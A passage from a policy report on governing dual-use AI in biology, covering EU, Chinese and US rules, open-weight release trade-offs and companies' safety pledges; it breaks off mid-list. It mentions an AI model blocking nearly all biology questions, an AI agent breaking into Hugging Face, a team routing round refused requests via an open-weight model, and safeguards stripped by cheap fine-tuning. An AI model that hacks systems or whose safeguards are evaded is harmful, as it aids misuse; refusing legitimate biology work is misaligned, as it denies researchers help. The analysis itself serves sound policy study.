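A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Companies that sign it must assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks for every model in this class. They send the AI Office a report on each model, explaining the risks and why they consider them acceptable. They also promise to submit a first report on a serious incident within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Companies that do not sign must show that they comply in some other way.

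The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Developers must publish a summary of their training data, and the Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk. Under the code, companies publish shortened versions of their safety plans and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they can remove sensitive details. A biologist outside the company might therefore never learn the test results for a model she uses.

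The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Fines can reach three percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

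This gives the AI Office a legal right that Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. It also gives companies a process set out in law with a chance to respond, which is close to what Anthropic requested during the dispute over Fable 5. It is too early to know whether the Commission would use these powers against a model that European companies and laboratories rely on. The powers would be less effective against an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

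### Money for AI in science

The Commission published its strategy for AI in science on 8 October 2025. Its centrepiece is the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE), which is meant to pool computing power, data, money and talent for scientists across the EU. In the strategy, the Commission set aside €600 million from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, for access to computing, and aimed to double the programme's annual spending on AI to more than €3 billion. RAISE began as a pilot in November 2025 with €107 million.

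Europe's ambition resembles that of the Genesis Mission, but the initial budget for RAISE is small. One strand of RAISE funds research on AI itself, including safe and secure frontier models, and the other applies AI to the sciences. Funding safety research is useful, but it does not ensure that anyone reviews models funded by other grants.

Some of that review comes from Horizon Europe's own rules. Applicants must check their projects for ethical and security problems, including possible misuse of the results, and the Commission can require a closer examination. Scientists with EU grants therefore face dual-use checks that the AI Act does not require. As in the United States, this safety review is a condition of public funding, so it does not cover privately funded developers.

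### What the simplification law postponed

In July 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a law that delayed the rules for high-risk AI. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national authorities, and states that keeping the original dates would have raised costs significantly. Elsewhere, the law explicitly cites competitiveness as a reason for standards that would help companies comply with several sets of rules at once. The reasons for the delay are more practical, though they clearly include concern about the cost to European companies.

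| Type of AI | Old date | New date | Connection to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and exam marking | August 2026 | December 2027 | Affects universities as employers and teachers, but not their experiments |
| AI in medical devices and diagnostics | August 2027 | August 2028 | Affects research that becomes a medical product |
| AI safety parts in machinery | August 2027 | August 2028, under machinery law | May affect some laboratory robots |
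| General-purpose models | August 2025 | No change | Affects models that scientists use for many tasks |
| Models made only for research | None | No change | Exempt from the start |

The medical delay matters most to patients. A hospital may wait an extra year for assurance that a tool for reading tumour samples meets the Act's requirements on data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Medical device law applies in the meantime. A diagnostic that reaches the market before August 2028 can also stay on sale without meeting the new duties, unless its design changes significantly.

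The delay changes almost nothing for dual-use biology. The high-risk rules would not have covered a university's protein model anyway. The law does not change the two research exclusions or postpone the duties to assess biological risks in general-purpose models. It does remove the Commission's power to give the code of practice general legal force, on the grounds that this was not strictly necessary.

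In other respects, the European Union strengthened oversight. The AI Office will supervise most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, or on one from the same corporate group. It can impose daily penalties on companies that refuse to cooperate with an investigation, and it must publish its decisions on fines and binding commitments for these systems.

### Faster approvals and DNA screening in one proposal

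The Biotech Act, which the Commission proposed on 16 December 2025, combines competitiveness and safety more directly. According to the European Parliament's summary, *European Biotech Act*, the proposal is meant to strengthen the industry's competitiveness, resilience and strategic autonomy. Biosecurity is one of the proposal's seven parts.

Much of the case for the Biotech Act rests on clinical trials. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Economic Area's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22 percent in 2013 to 12 percent in 2023, while China's rose from 5 to 18 percent. A trial in several EU countries takes 113 days on average to be approved, compared with 60 or fewer in most competing regions. The proposal would shorten these procedures and give selected biotechnology projects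 faster permits and help with funding.

It would also support "trusted" testing environments, where developers could combine AI models with laboratory experiments and small-scale production. The examples are medical and include predicting where a gene-editing tool will cut DNA and matching engineered immune cells to a patient's cancer. Other projects would improve the quality of biological and health data for training AI.

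The biosecurity part covers "biotechnology products of concern", a limited set with significant potential for misuse, such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens. It provides for screening, reporting and tracking suspicious transactions, and enforcement. Because it is a market law, it could apply to suppliers regardless of who pays for the order, unlike the American screening policy. Mehta and Hopkins list the EU effort as one of several parallel to the American one.

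Here competitiveness is a reason to add a safety rule. The Commission says that some EU countries have no screening rules and that the rules in others differ, which raises costs and puts careful companies at a disadvantage. American DNA suppliers made a similar argument. A single European rule would also make it harder for customers to avoid screening by ordering from a neighbouring country.

The European Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment before making the proposal, because it considered the matter politically urgent. It told the European Parliament (2026) that it was dealing with health first for the same reason, and that an analysis would follow. The analysis appeared on 26 May 2026, more than five months after the proposal, according to ESWI's *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive* (2026). Legislators and the public had to start judging the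 faster approvals and the new security duties without it.

The two halves of the package have also moved at different speeds. On 16 June 2026 health ministers agreed their position on a companion directive about genetically modified microbes and organ processing, but held only a first debate on the main regulation, Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive* reports. The regulation covers DNA screening but also contains most of the measures to help industry, so its slower progress does not show that ministers put speed before safety. Their position on the directive also includes a limit on companies. A first authorisation to sell a modified microbe would last no more than ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul*.

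The European Parliament still had to settle its own position before negotiating a final text with the ministers. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expected the Commission to propose a second Biotech Act, on industrial uses, later in the year.

### Do EU rules slow European science?

The Commission's evidence supports a narrower complaint. Europe publishes about as many leading life-science papers as the United States or China, by the Commission's count, but it does worse at turning discoveries into products. Slow approval of clinical trials is part of the reason, but so is a shortage of investment. Between 2015 and mid-2025, investors put about €219 billion of venture capital into American health biotechnology companies and €25 billion into European ones.

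The Commission also asked what holds back AI in research and development. Of 359 respondents, 59 percent named difficulties implementing regulations, and 61 percent named technological problems. These figures do not measure the effect of the AI Act, because the question did not single out one law and companies and business associations made up about two-fifths of the respondents. The consultation ended in November 2025, before the high-risk duties were due to apply, so the answers about regulation could reflect fear of future rules, frustration with existing laws on data and medicines, or both.

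The AI Act is a poor explanation for any slowdown in basic research, because it exempts models built solely for such research. It could still discourage a university from turning one of these models into a medical product. It could also lead a foreign company to release its general-purpose models later in Europe than elsewhere, which would hurt laboratories that depend on them.

### Does the exemption leave dual-use models unexamined?

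The research exemption only partly explains the gap that its critics correctly identify. Without the exemption, the Belgian team would still not have to give the AI Office a biological risk assessment, because its protein model is neither high-risk nor general-purpose. A company with a much broader chatbot would have to assess whether the chatbot could help someone make a weapon, even if the protein model were more useful for one difficult step.

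One reason for this difference is that a chatbot reaches far more people and can guide someone with little training, while a protein model needs an expert and a laboratory. Another is that most biological models are harmless, so requiring every research group to file the same paperwork as OpenAI would be a heavy burden for little benefit. These reasons support a light or selective review, but they do not justify ignoring a model trained on dangerous viruses, especially once its developer plans to release the weights.

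The Biotech Act would fill only part of the gap. The European Commission promises to monitor biological risks that AI makes possible, but its outline of the biosecurity chapter deals with products and transactions and does not mention reviewing a model before release. If the Belgian team posted its model, European DNA suppliers might catch a dangerous order that resulted, but they could not stop one placed with a careless supplier elsewhere. Legislators could add a pre-release review for the small number of high-risk biological models while the proposal is under negotiation.

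## China, open-weight models and the argument that withholding only helps rivals

The EU's power to withdraw a model does little about weights people have already downloaded. Many of the most capable open-weight models now come from Chinese companies, with their government's encouragement. The success of these models supports an argument against caution, which is that a country withholding its own model loses users without protecting anyone if a rival will soon give away an equivalent.

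The argument has some merit when the concern is well-equipped attackers, who may be able to get the same capability elsewhere. It is weaker for terrorists and amateurs, who depend on what others publish. A delay of a few months can also be worthwhile if defenders use the time well.

### China's plans for AI in science

China's main AI plan is *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*, or "AI Plus", which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025. It puts science first among six fields and aims for faster discoveries "from zero to one", meaning fundamental breakthroughs. It calls for large scientific models, open datasets, research facilities upgraded for AI, and closer work between AI developers and biomanufacturers, which use living cells to make products. By 2027, China is to "take the lead" in integrating AI with all six fields.

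Like the Genesis order, AI Plus is ambitious but does not address biosafety or dual-use research. Its safety clause covers opaque models, false outputs and algorithmic bias, and calls for monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response.

Chinese public institutions were already building AI tools for science. The Chinese Academy of Sciences has connected its Panshi science model to 170 million papers and more than 300 computing tools, according to *AI+科学技术让发现提速、转化提效、方法可证* (2025), a news article in a Chinese science journal. The model supports a closed loop from hypothesis to experiment. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, has released Intern-S1, a general model with extra training on scientific data, and a platform with more than 200 specialised agents. Anyone can download Intern-S1's weights, as they can with Evo 2.

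The Beijing municipal government's *北京市加快人工智能赋能的科学研究高质量发展行动计划*, a draft plan for AI in science from 2025 to 2027, is more openly competitive. One of its aims is for the city to seize the "commanding heights" of emerging industries. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) find that China has increasingly treated AI as an engine of growth since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1.

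### What Chinese rules require

China has binding law on dangerous biology and binding rules on public AI services, but apparently no binding rule written for AI models that could help someone make a biological weapon.

| Rule | Binding? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021 | Yes | Risk assessment, and approval or registration, for riskier biotechnology research |
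| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | Yes, for services offered to the public | Duties on content, data, privacy and labelling, and security assessments for some services |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, 2025 | No | Keeping sensitive weapons data out of training, among many other measures |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework, 2025 | No | Stronger safeguards above one threshold and a halt above another |

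The Biosecurity Law applies regardless of who pays for the research, unlike the White House funding policy. It divides biotechnology research into high, medium and low risk. Only organisations legally established in China may do high- or medium-risk work, and they must assess the dangers and plan for emergencies. Legislators wrote these categories for biotechnology, so it is unclear whether a team that only trains a model on virus data would need approval.

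The 2023 measures do not cover research or internal use, according to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a study of open-weight release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) says the measures apply to both open and closed models but focus more on content, intellectual property and users' rights than on testing for unexpected abilities.

Framework 2.0, which two bodies under China's internet regulator published in September 2025, about three weeks after AI Plus, comes closest to addressing dual-use science. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that its drafters warned that terrorists might use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". For open models, the drafters recommended only that developers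 better assess how flaws spread from one model to others.

Guidance like this can quickly become a standard in China. Ten days after publishing the framework, the standards body invited organisations to help draft a formal system for grading AI risks.

Shanghai AI Laboratory published its own framework in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy. It sets "yellow lines", which call for stronger safeguards and controlled deployment, and "red lines", at which developers should stop. In tests published that month, the laboratory found no model over a red line, but could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. It is hard for developers to control the deployment of a model when anyone can download its weights.

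Less is known about what China does in practice, but Sheehan and Singer judge that it gives development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice. A national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. Its American translators are unsure whether regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given the "cutthroat competition" in the industry. That competition is mostly among Chinese companies, so it would weaken enforcement even without an American rival.

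### Why both governments favour open weights

The American AI Action Plan also supports open-weight models, and both governments see them as a way to spread their own technology. Most countries cannot train a leading model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites research finding that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with the chips used for AI, and that the United States has about three-quarters of the computing performance of the world's large AI clusters, while China has about 15 percent. For a ministry or university elsewhere, downloading a finished model is often the most realistic way to run one under local control.

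The country that supplies a model gains influence over what people build on it. China's State Council wants "internationally influential" open-source projects and help for poorer countries, and it encourages universities to give students course credit for open-source work. A later Chinese plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (translated by CSET), promises a "globally leading" open-source ecosystem. The United States wants its partners to adopt a full set of American technology, from chips to models.

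Neither the American nor the Chinese government can easily take back what its developers publish. Commey points out that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. China's rules on public services give it no power over copies held abroad.

### How far behind open models are

The newest measurement covers only cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that leading open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In its tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Commey, who cites these figures, cautions that the evidence on longer attacks comes from only a few simulated networks.

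There is no equally recent figure for biology. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on laboratory troubleshooting and unwritten know-how before releasing it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and that Chinese open models did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance. OpenAI's testers concluded that releasing the model could add new biological capabilities, and the company released it.

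Zhang cites an estimated lag of six months to a year across all subjects. But a model that anyone can download may still be hard to use. Moonshot, a Chinese company, published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 but recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. A national laboratory could manage that, but a lone attacker would probably have to rent the computers or use a smaller model.

### The case against withholding

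Suppose an American developer has a model that is useful to both attackers and defenders, and expects a Chinese rival to publish an equivalent within months. If the developer withholds its model, a foreign intelligence service might not have to wait for the rival's, since it could steal the weights or build its own model. Small companies, hospitals and university laboratories have fewer alternatives, so withholding the model would delay defenders more than attackers, and customers would move to the rival.

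In July 2026, after an AI agent broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events with leading commercial models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, so the team finished the analysis with GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran on its own computers. The biologists who could not use Fable 5 for virology had a comparable problem, although nobody has shown that an open model would have served them as well.

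The case against withholding assumes that the rival will publish its model and that the model will be good enough for the dangerous task. An open model can match a closed one on a general benchmark and still be worse at designing a toxin.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models mathematically how competition affects safety. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest score for skill minus safety wins. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

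A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 minus *e*, and a disaster at 0, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. If every team knows the others' skill, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were more careful than that, the runner-up could gain by cutting its own safety work and overtaking the leader.

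With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the probability of disaster is 80 percent. Raising the lead to 0.4 cuts that probability to 20 percent. Halving the enmity but keeping the lead at 0.1 cuts it to 60 percent.

In the race model, the leader has a reason to withhold its work, because publishing the weights would help the runner-up catch up, and a smaller lead leaves less room for safety precautions. But the model covers only a single race that ends when one team wins. It leaves out defenders who might use a published AI model and terrorists who might misuse it, so it is a poor guide to whether a particular scientific tool should be released.

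### Who the delay affects

Commey's model starts after a developer has built a dual-use model. The developer can keep it under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before releasing it publicly, publish the weights at once with safeguards, or publish them with few restrictions. The main assumptions are:

- Skilled attackers and ordinary defenders each find a substitute at a random time, with a constant chance per month and independently of each other.
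- A substitute is either good enough or useless.
- Skilled attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some amateurs.
- Releasing the weights carries an extra one-time cost because nobody can recall them.

Commey's central result is that withholding gives skilled attackers more time with the capability than defenders if and only if the attackers find substitutes faster. In the baseline, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute, and defenders take 1.43.

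That result alone does not mean the developer should publish, because release also helps amateurs and may cause irreversible harm. With the baseline numbers, giving defenders early access is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, and both are much better than permanent control.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent of them, early access for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and release with few restrictions in 6.8 percent. Commey chose the ranges for the assumptions rather than estimating them from data, so these percentages are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3 percent with wider ones. The model is more useful for identifying what a developer needs to measure than for deciding whether to publish.

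### What six months can buy

Suppose an American company finds that its new protein model can redesign toxins so that DNA screening software misses them, much as Microsoft found with existing tools. The company expects that attackers will get an equivalent from a Chinese release in six months, on average. It immediately tells the screening software's makers and withholds its model for six months.

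The delay creates a head start only if DNA suppliers install a fix before the attackers get a substitute and before the American company publishes. Commey gives the probability as:

P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which suppliers install the fix, λ is the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ is the delay in years. If attackers take six months on average, λ is 2 per year. If the fix takes ten months on average, as Microsoft's work with its partners did, μ is 1.2 per year. The probability of success is then 0.375 × 0.80, or about 30 percent.

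| Average time to install the fix | Chance of success with a 6-month delay | Chance with a 12-month delay | Harm the fix must prevent for 6 months to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 30% | 36% | 20 months of benefits |
| 4 months | 55% | 60% | 11 months of benefits |
| 2 months | 74% | 75% | 8 months of benefits |
| 1 month | 86% | 86% | 7 months of benefits |

The last column adds a simple break-even test to Commey's formula, measuring harm in months of the benefits that legitimate users would get from the model. Those users lose six months of benefits in a six-month delay, so with a 30 percent chance of success the fix must prevent harm worth 6 ÷ 0.30, or 20 months of benefits. This overstates the loss if users can switch to the Chinese model when it comes out. The test also ignores misuse that the delay postpones but doesn't prevent, and counting it would further strengthen the case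 for delay.

Speeding up the fix helps much more than extending the delay. Doubling the delay adds six percentage points to the chance of a ten-month fix, while cutting the installation time to two months adds 44. If nobody works on a fix, the chance of a head start is zero however long the company waits. The company should therefore have its evidence ready on the first day, help the software makers test their fix, and pay for small suppliers to install it if necessary.

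The formula describes one typical installation. Some suppliers do not screen at all, so even if screening had an 86 percent chance of success, an attacker could order from one of them instead.

### Two objections from opposite directions

Abiri also believes that AI capabilities spread quickly, but he concludes that countries need more oversight. For biology, he names DNA screening, risk evaluations of models and legal liability. These safeguards can work whichever country's model an attacker uses, so they remain useful after a rival publishes. Even if an American company is right that withholding a particular model is futile, that isn't a good reason to skip the safety tests.

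His account of the race also shows a weakness in the case against withholding. If an American developer publishes because it expects a Chinese release, and a Chinese developer reasons the same way, each makes the other's prediction come true. A rival's release is then partly a response to the developer's own policy, but the worked example treats the two as independent.

Gomes objects to withholding because it can push people toward tools that nobody supervises. The evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69 percent of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned AI tools. These examples show that people get around restrictions, but not that someone who can't get a dangerous biology model will find another one as good.

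His stronger point is that keeping a closed model's weights secret does not make it safe if customers can retrain it. Researchers used OpenAI's own customisation service to remove the safeguards from one of its models with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

Gomes mainly opposes restriction "without governed alternatives". He expects monitored services with subsidised access to keep more people where someone can audit their work, which is close to managed access. He would prefer to build checks into chips so that they keep a verifiable record of large training runs. Older chips without such checks would stay in use for years. The plan would also need the cooperation of a few manufacturers, and it offers little help with a model that is ready for release now.

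### Terrorists and amateurs

The case against withholding an AI model is weakest for attackers who have few alternatives to it. In Commey's model, a skilled attacker who needs six months on average to find a substitute has a 37 percent chance of still lacking one after six months. Compared with withholding, immediate release therefore gives that attacker, on average, 37 percent of the released AI model's full benefit at that date. An amateur with almost no other source gains nearly all of it.

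It also matters whether the rival publishes its model or keeps it closed. A Chinese company's closed model can remove an American lead without helping terrorists. If the company publishes the weights, terrorists can get them too, and the American restriction loses most of its value. Each country's caution therefore protects the public much better if the other is also cautious.

The American and Chinese governments share an interest in preventing this misuse. A terrorist who uses a Chinese model to make a pathogen could harm people in China, and China's Framework 2.0 warns about roughly the same people as American officials do. The governments could agree to test the most capable open-weight models for help with biological weapons before release, and to hold back the few that fail. Either side could detect some violations by downloading and testing the other's published models. This would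 be easier than inspecting secret training runs, but it would catch a dangerous model only after release.

The AI researcher David Krueger, whom Zhang quotes, told Canadian MPs that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". An agreement between the two countries would also have to specify what kind of attacker testers should assume, because a model that adds little for a trained virologist might help a beginner a great deal. Otherwise, two honest laboratories could reach opposite conclusions. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes, including prior knowledge, money and time, before testing begins. It would be sensible for the countries to agree on this first.

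### The US–China dialogue

On 25 September 2026, after a summit in Washington, the White House announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI, and a direct channel for reporting AI incidents. It called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's State Council confirmed the same terms but kept the word "AI" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

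Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists biological weapons among the risks that concern both countries. It also quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who said a treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and an investor who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer the calls.

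Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi called for joint work to prevent security risks. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that Trump urged caution about AI's dangers but rejected any "globalist" regulation of it.

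China's account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Days earlier, Washington had tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the meeting. The terms announced in September do not require developers in either country to test open-weight models or delay their release.

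## Voluntary pledges by companies and scientists, from Seoul to the White House accord

Neither the United States nor China appears to require developers to test whether an open-weight model could help with biological weapons before releasing it. Many scientists and companies have promised some form of safety testing anyway. The scientists signed as individuals and set up almost no way to check one another. The companies made more detailed promises, but OpenAI and Anthropic later wrote policies under which a competitor's conduct or progress could loosen their obligations.

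### The protein designers' ten promises

*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) grew out of an October 2023 meeting at the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design. More than 100 senior scientists from over 20 countries signed initially, according to UW Medicine's *Protein designers join call for responsible AI development*. By April 2025 it had 186 signatories, including the institute's director, David Baker, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024. GeekWire noted that no Google DeepMind researchers were among the early signers, but two had joined by April 2025. At least six signatories work at Chinese institutions, so scientists in the United States and China have made the same promises.

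The signatories promise to evaluate their protein design software continuously and to reduce any meaningful risks they find. The suggested measures are to test a system before release and to limit its release if risks remain. The signatories also promise to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that can show they follow the industry's screening standards.

The signatories promise less about data. The principles call for experts to assess whether releasing a model, its weights, its training data or its methods would add to existing risks, but none of the ten commitments specifically restricts a dataset. The text also says that risks should never be "used as an unjustified excuse to limit open science".

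The text provides for no outside check on compliance, and there appears to be no public audit of the signatories. Each signatory decides how to carry out the commitments. Signatories promise to report worrying research practices, which could include a colleague's. Their signatures do not commit their universities or companies.

Some signatories' conduct is public, however. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft signed, and their study of redesigned toxins helped improve DNA screening, in line with the fourth commitment. Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, two of the scientists behind Evo 2, also signed. Their team removed dangerous viruses from the training data and tested the result before posting the weights. This fits the pledge, although the team itself judged the remaining risk acceptable.

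The wider field has documented much less than these prominent laboratories. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, found documented safeguards for 95 percent of frontier language models but only 1.4 percent of other biological AI models. These figures suggest that two years of good intentions among the field's leaders have not made safeguards routine. They are not a test of the pledge, because Epoch did not single out the signatories and many protein tools are too harmless to need safeguards.

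The promise about DNA suppliers is the easiest to check, since every purchase leaves an invoice. American scientists with federal life-sciences money will have to keep it anyway as the November 2026 screening policy takes effect. The promise therefore adds most for scientists abroad and those with private funding. A follow-up meeting in January 2025, the *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, recommended work on screening that works on AI-designed sequences and on weighing the risks and benefits of design tools.

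### The Asilomar anniversary

In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar, in California, to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The following year, the National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the laboratories it funded, which tied the scientists' precautions to research funding.

The anniversary meeting in February 2025 produced 27 "entreaties" on biotechnology governance, according to Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines*. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* explains that the organisers published an entreaty only if at least 30 participants signed it. There was therefore no single statement that everyone signed. Because an entreaty is an appeal, compliance is harder to define than it is for the protein designers' promise about DNA suppliers.

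While the meeting was still going on, some 49 organisations and 41 individuals signed a statement questioning the democratic legitimacy of anything it might propose, according to GMWatch (2025), a signatory critical of genetic engineering. Their complaint also applies to the protein designers. Specialists know best what their tools can do, but the public bears much of the risk and had no say in how much the specialists should accept.

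### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to assess the severe risks of its most advanced models and to set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

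Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that gives a beginner substantial help in making a dangerous virus. Its testers find that a new model does this and that the model's filters fail to stop determined users. Under the Seoul commitments, the company should not release the model. But the same company chose the threshold, designed the test and judged the filters, and it could have made any of these decisions in a way that allowed the release.

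The companies also promised to report publicly on how they carry this out, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information out of proportion to the public benefit. They could share withheld details with trusted parties such as their own governments. They had until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks, and some missed the deadline.

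Companies do much of their public reporting in the documents that accompany a new model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three such documents, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. Each had useful details that the others lacked. All three gave too few examples of the test material and too little detail about how testers had tried to draw out the model's abilities. An outside biologist could learn a company's conclusions but would struggle to judge whether the test was hard enough.

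Outside evaluators can supply some of what is missing. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published an assessment of OpenAI models in which it acknowledged that it had not systematically tested whether users could get around the safeguards. It concluded that the models' potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. OpenAI's willingness to allow this is a point in favour of voluntary testing, although a less confident company could decline.

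### Paris, CAISI and a shorter review

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. US Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. Britain instead said the text was not clear enough about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Competitiveness was thus prominent in the American position but not in Britain's stated reasons. The refusals had little direct effect on safety review, because the declaration did not require developers to do any testing and the Seoul commitments did not depend on it.

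Four months later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that regulation had been used "under the guise of national security". CAISI's mission included helping American companies, assessing foreign AI systems and opposing what the department considered unnecessary foreign regulation of American technology. The institute and its British counterpart both lost "safety" from their names and continued to work on biological risks, but only the American institute had national competition added to its mission. CAISI still tests American models by agreement with their developers, and it examined Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026.

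A change to the executive order President Trump signed that month is better evidence of pressure on a particular rule. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft included a request for developers to provide access to advanced models 90 days before release, and that the final version shortened this to a month. PPC Land relays a consultant's account that Trump had put off signing the 90-day version after objections from industry, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser.

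The government therefore narrowed the review before adopting it, plausibly because of business pressure, although the account of that pressure comes from one consultant. Even the shorter period gave the government more notice than it had before. The companies praised the result, and Anthropic called it "an important step in strengthening America's leadership in AI", according to Fortune (2026).

### Promises that depend on rivals

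The companies' own policies contain the most direct written evidence that competition changed a safety commitment. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests for severe risks. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

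Anthropic went further in February 2026. Its earlier policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards were not adequate for the model it was developing. The new version dropped that commitment for cases where Anthropic lacked a "significant lead" over its competitors.

The two clauses would work differently in practice. Suppose a company needs three more months to build filters for a model that gives dangerous help with viruses, and a competitor has just released an equally capable model without filters. OpenAI's clause would let it consider weaker safeguards, on the theory that the same help is already available elsewhere. Anthropic's policy depends more on the competitor's progress than on its safeguards, so if the two companies are equally advanced, Anthropic no longer has to pause, even if its rival has been perfectly careful.

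Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's mathematical model of a race predicts something very similar, because the leading team can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Anthropic's policy makes this a rule. A reasonable argument for the policy is that a careful company that stops while others continue may lose its influence over how the technology develops. But every developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest can make the same argument, and if they all act on it, none of them will pause.

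The two clauses are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, which both companies had signed. The promise not to develop or deploy a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a company that has fallen behind. A company could reply that it sets its own thresholds, so a rival's release can change which risks count as intolerable, and no one has the authority to settle the question.

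Both clauses concern companies, and an American rival can trigger either one as easily as a Chinese rival can. National rivalry may add to the pressure described in the policies, because Chinese developers increase the competition and are outside any agreement among American firms, but it is not the documented reason for the change.

A company can also loosen its policy without becoming less careful. Four months after Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. NTI (2026) found that some companies' policies were slowing public access to AI agents that operate biological tools. So far, competition has visibly changed what these companies say they would do in an extreme case, but their everyday restrictions on biology remain strict.

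### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of its text. Each company must:

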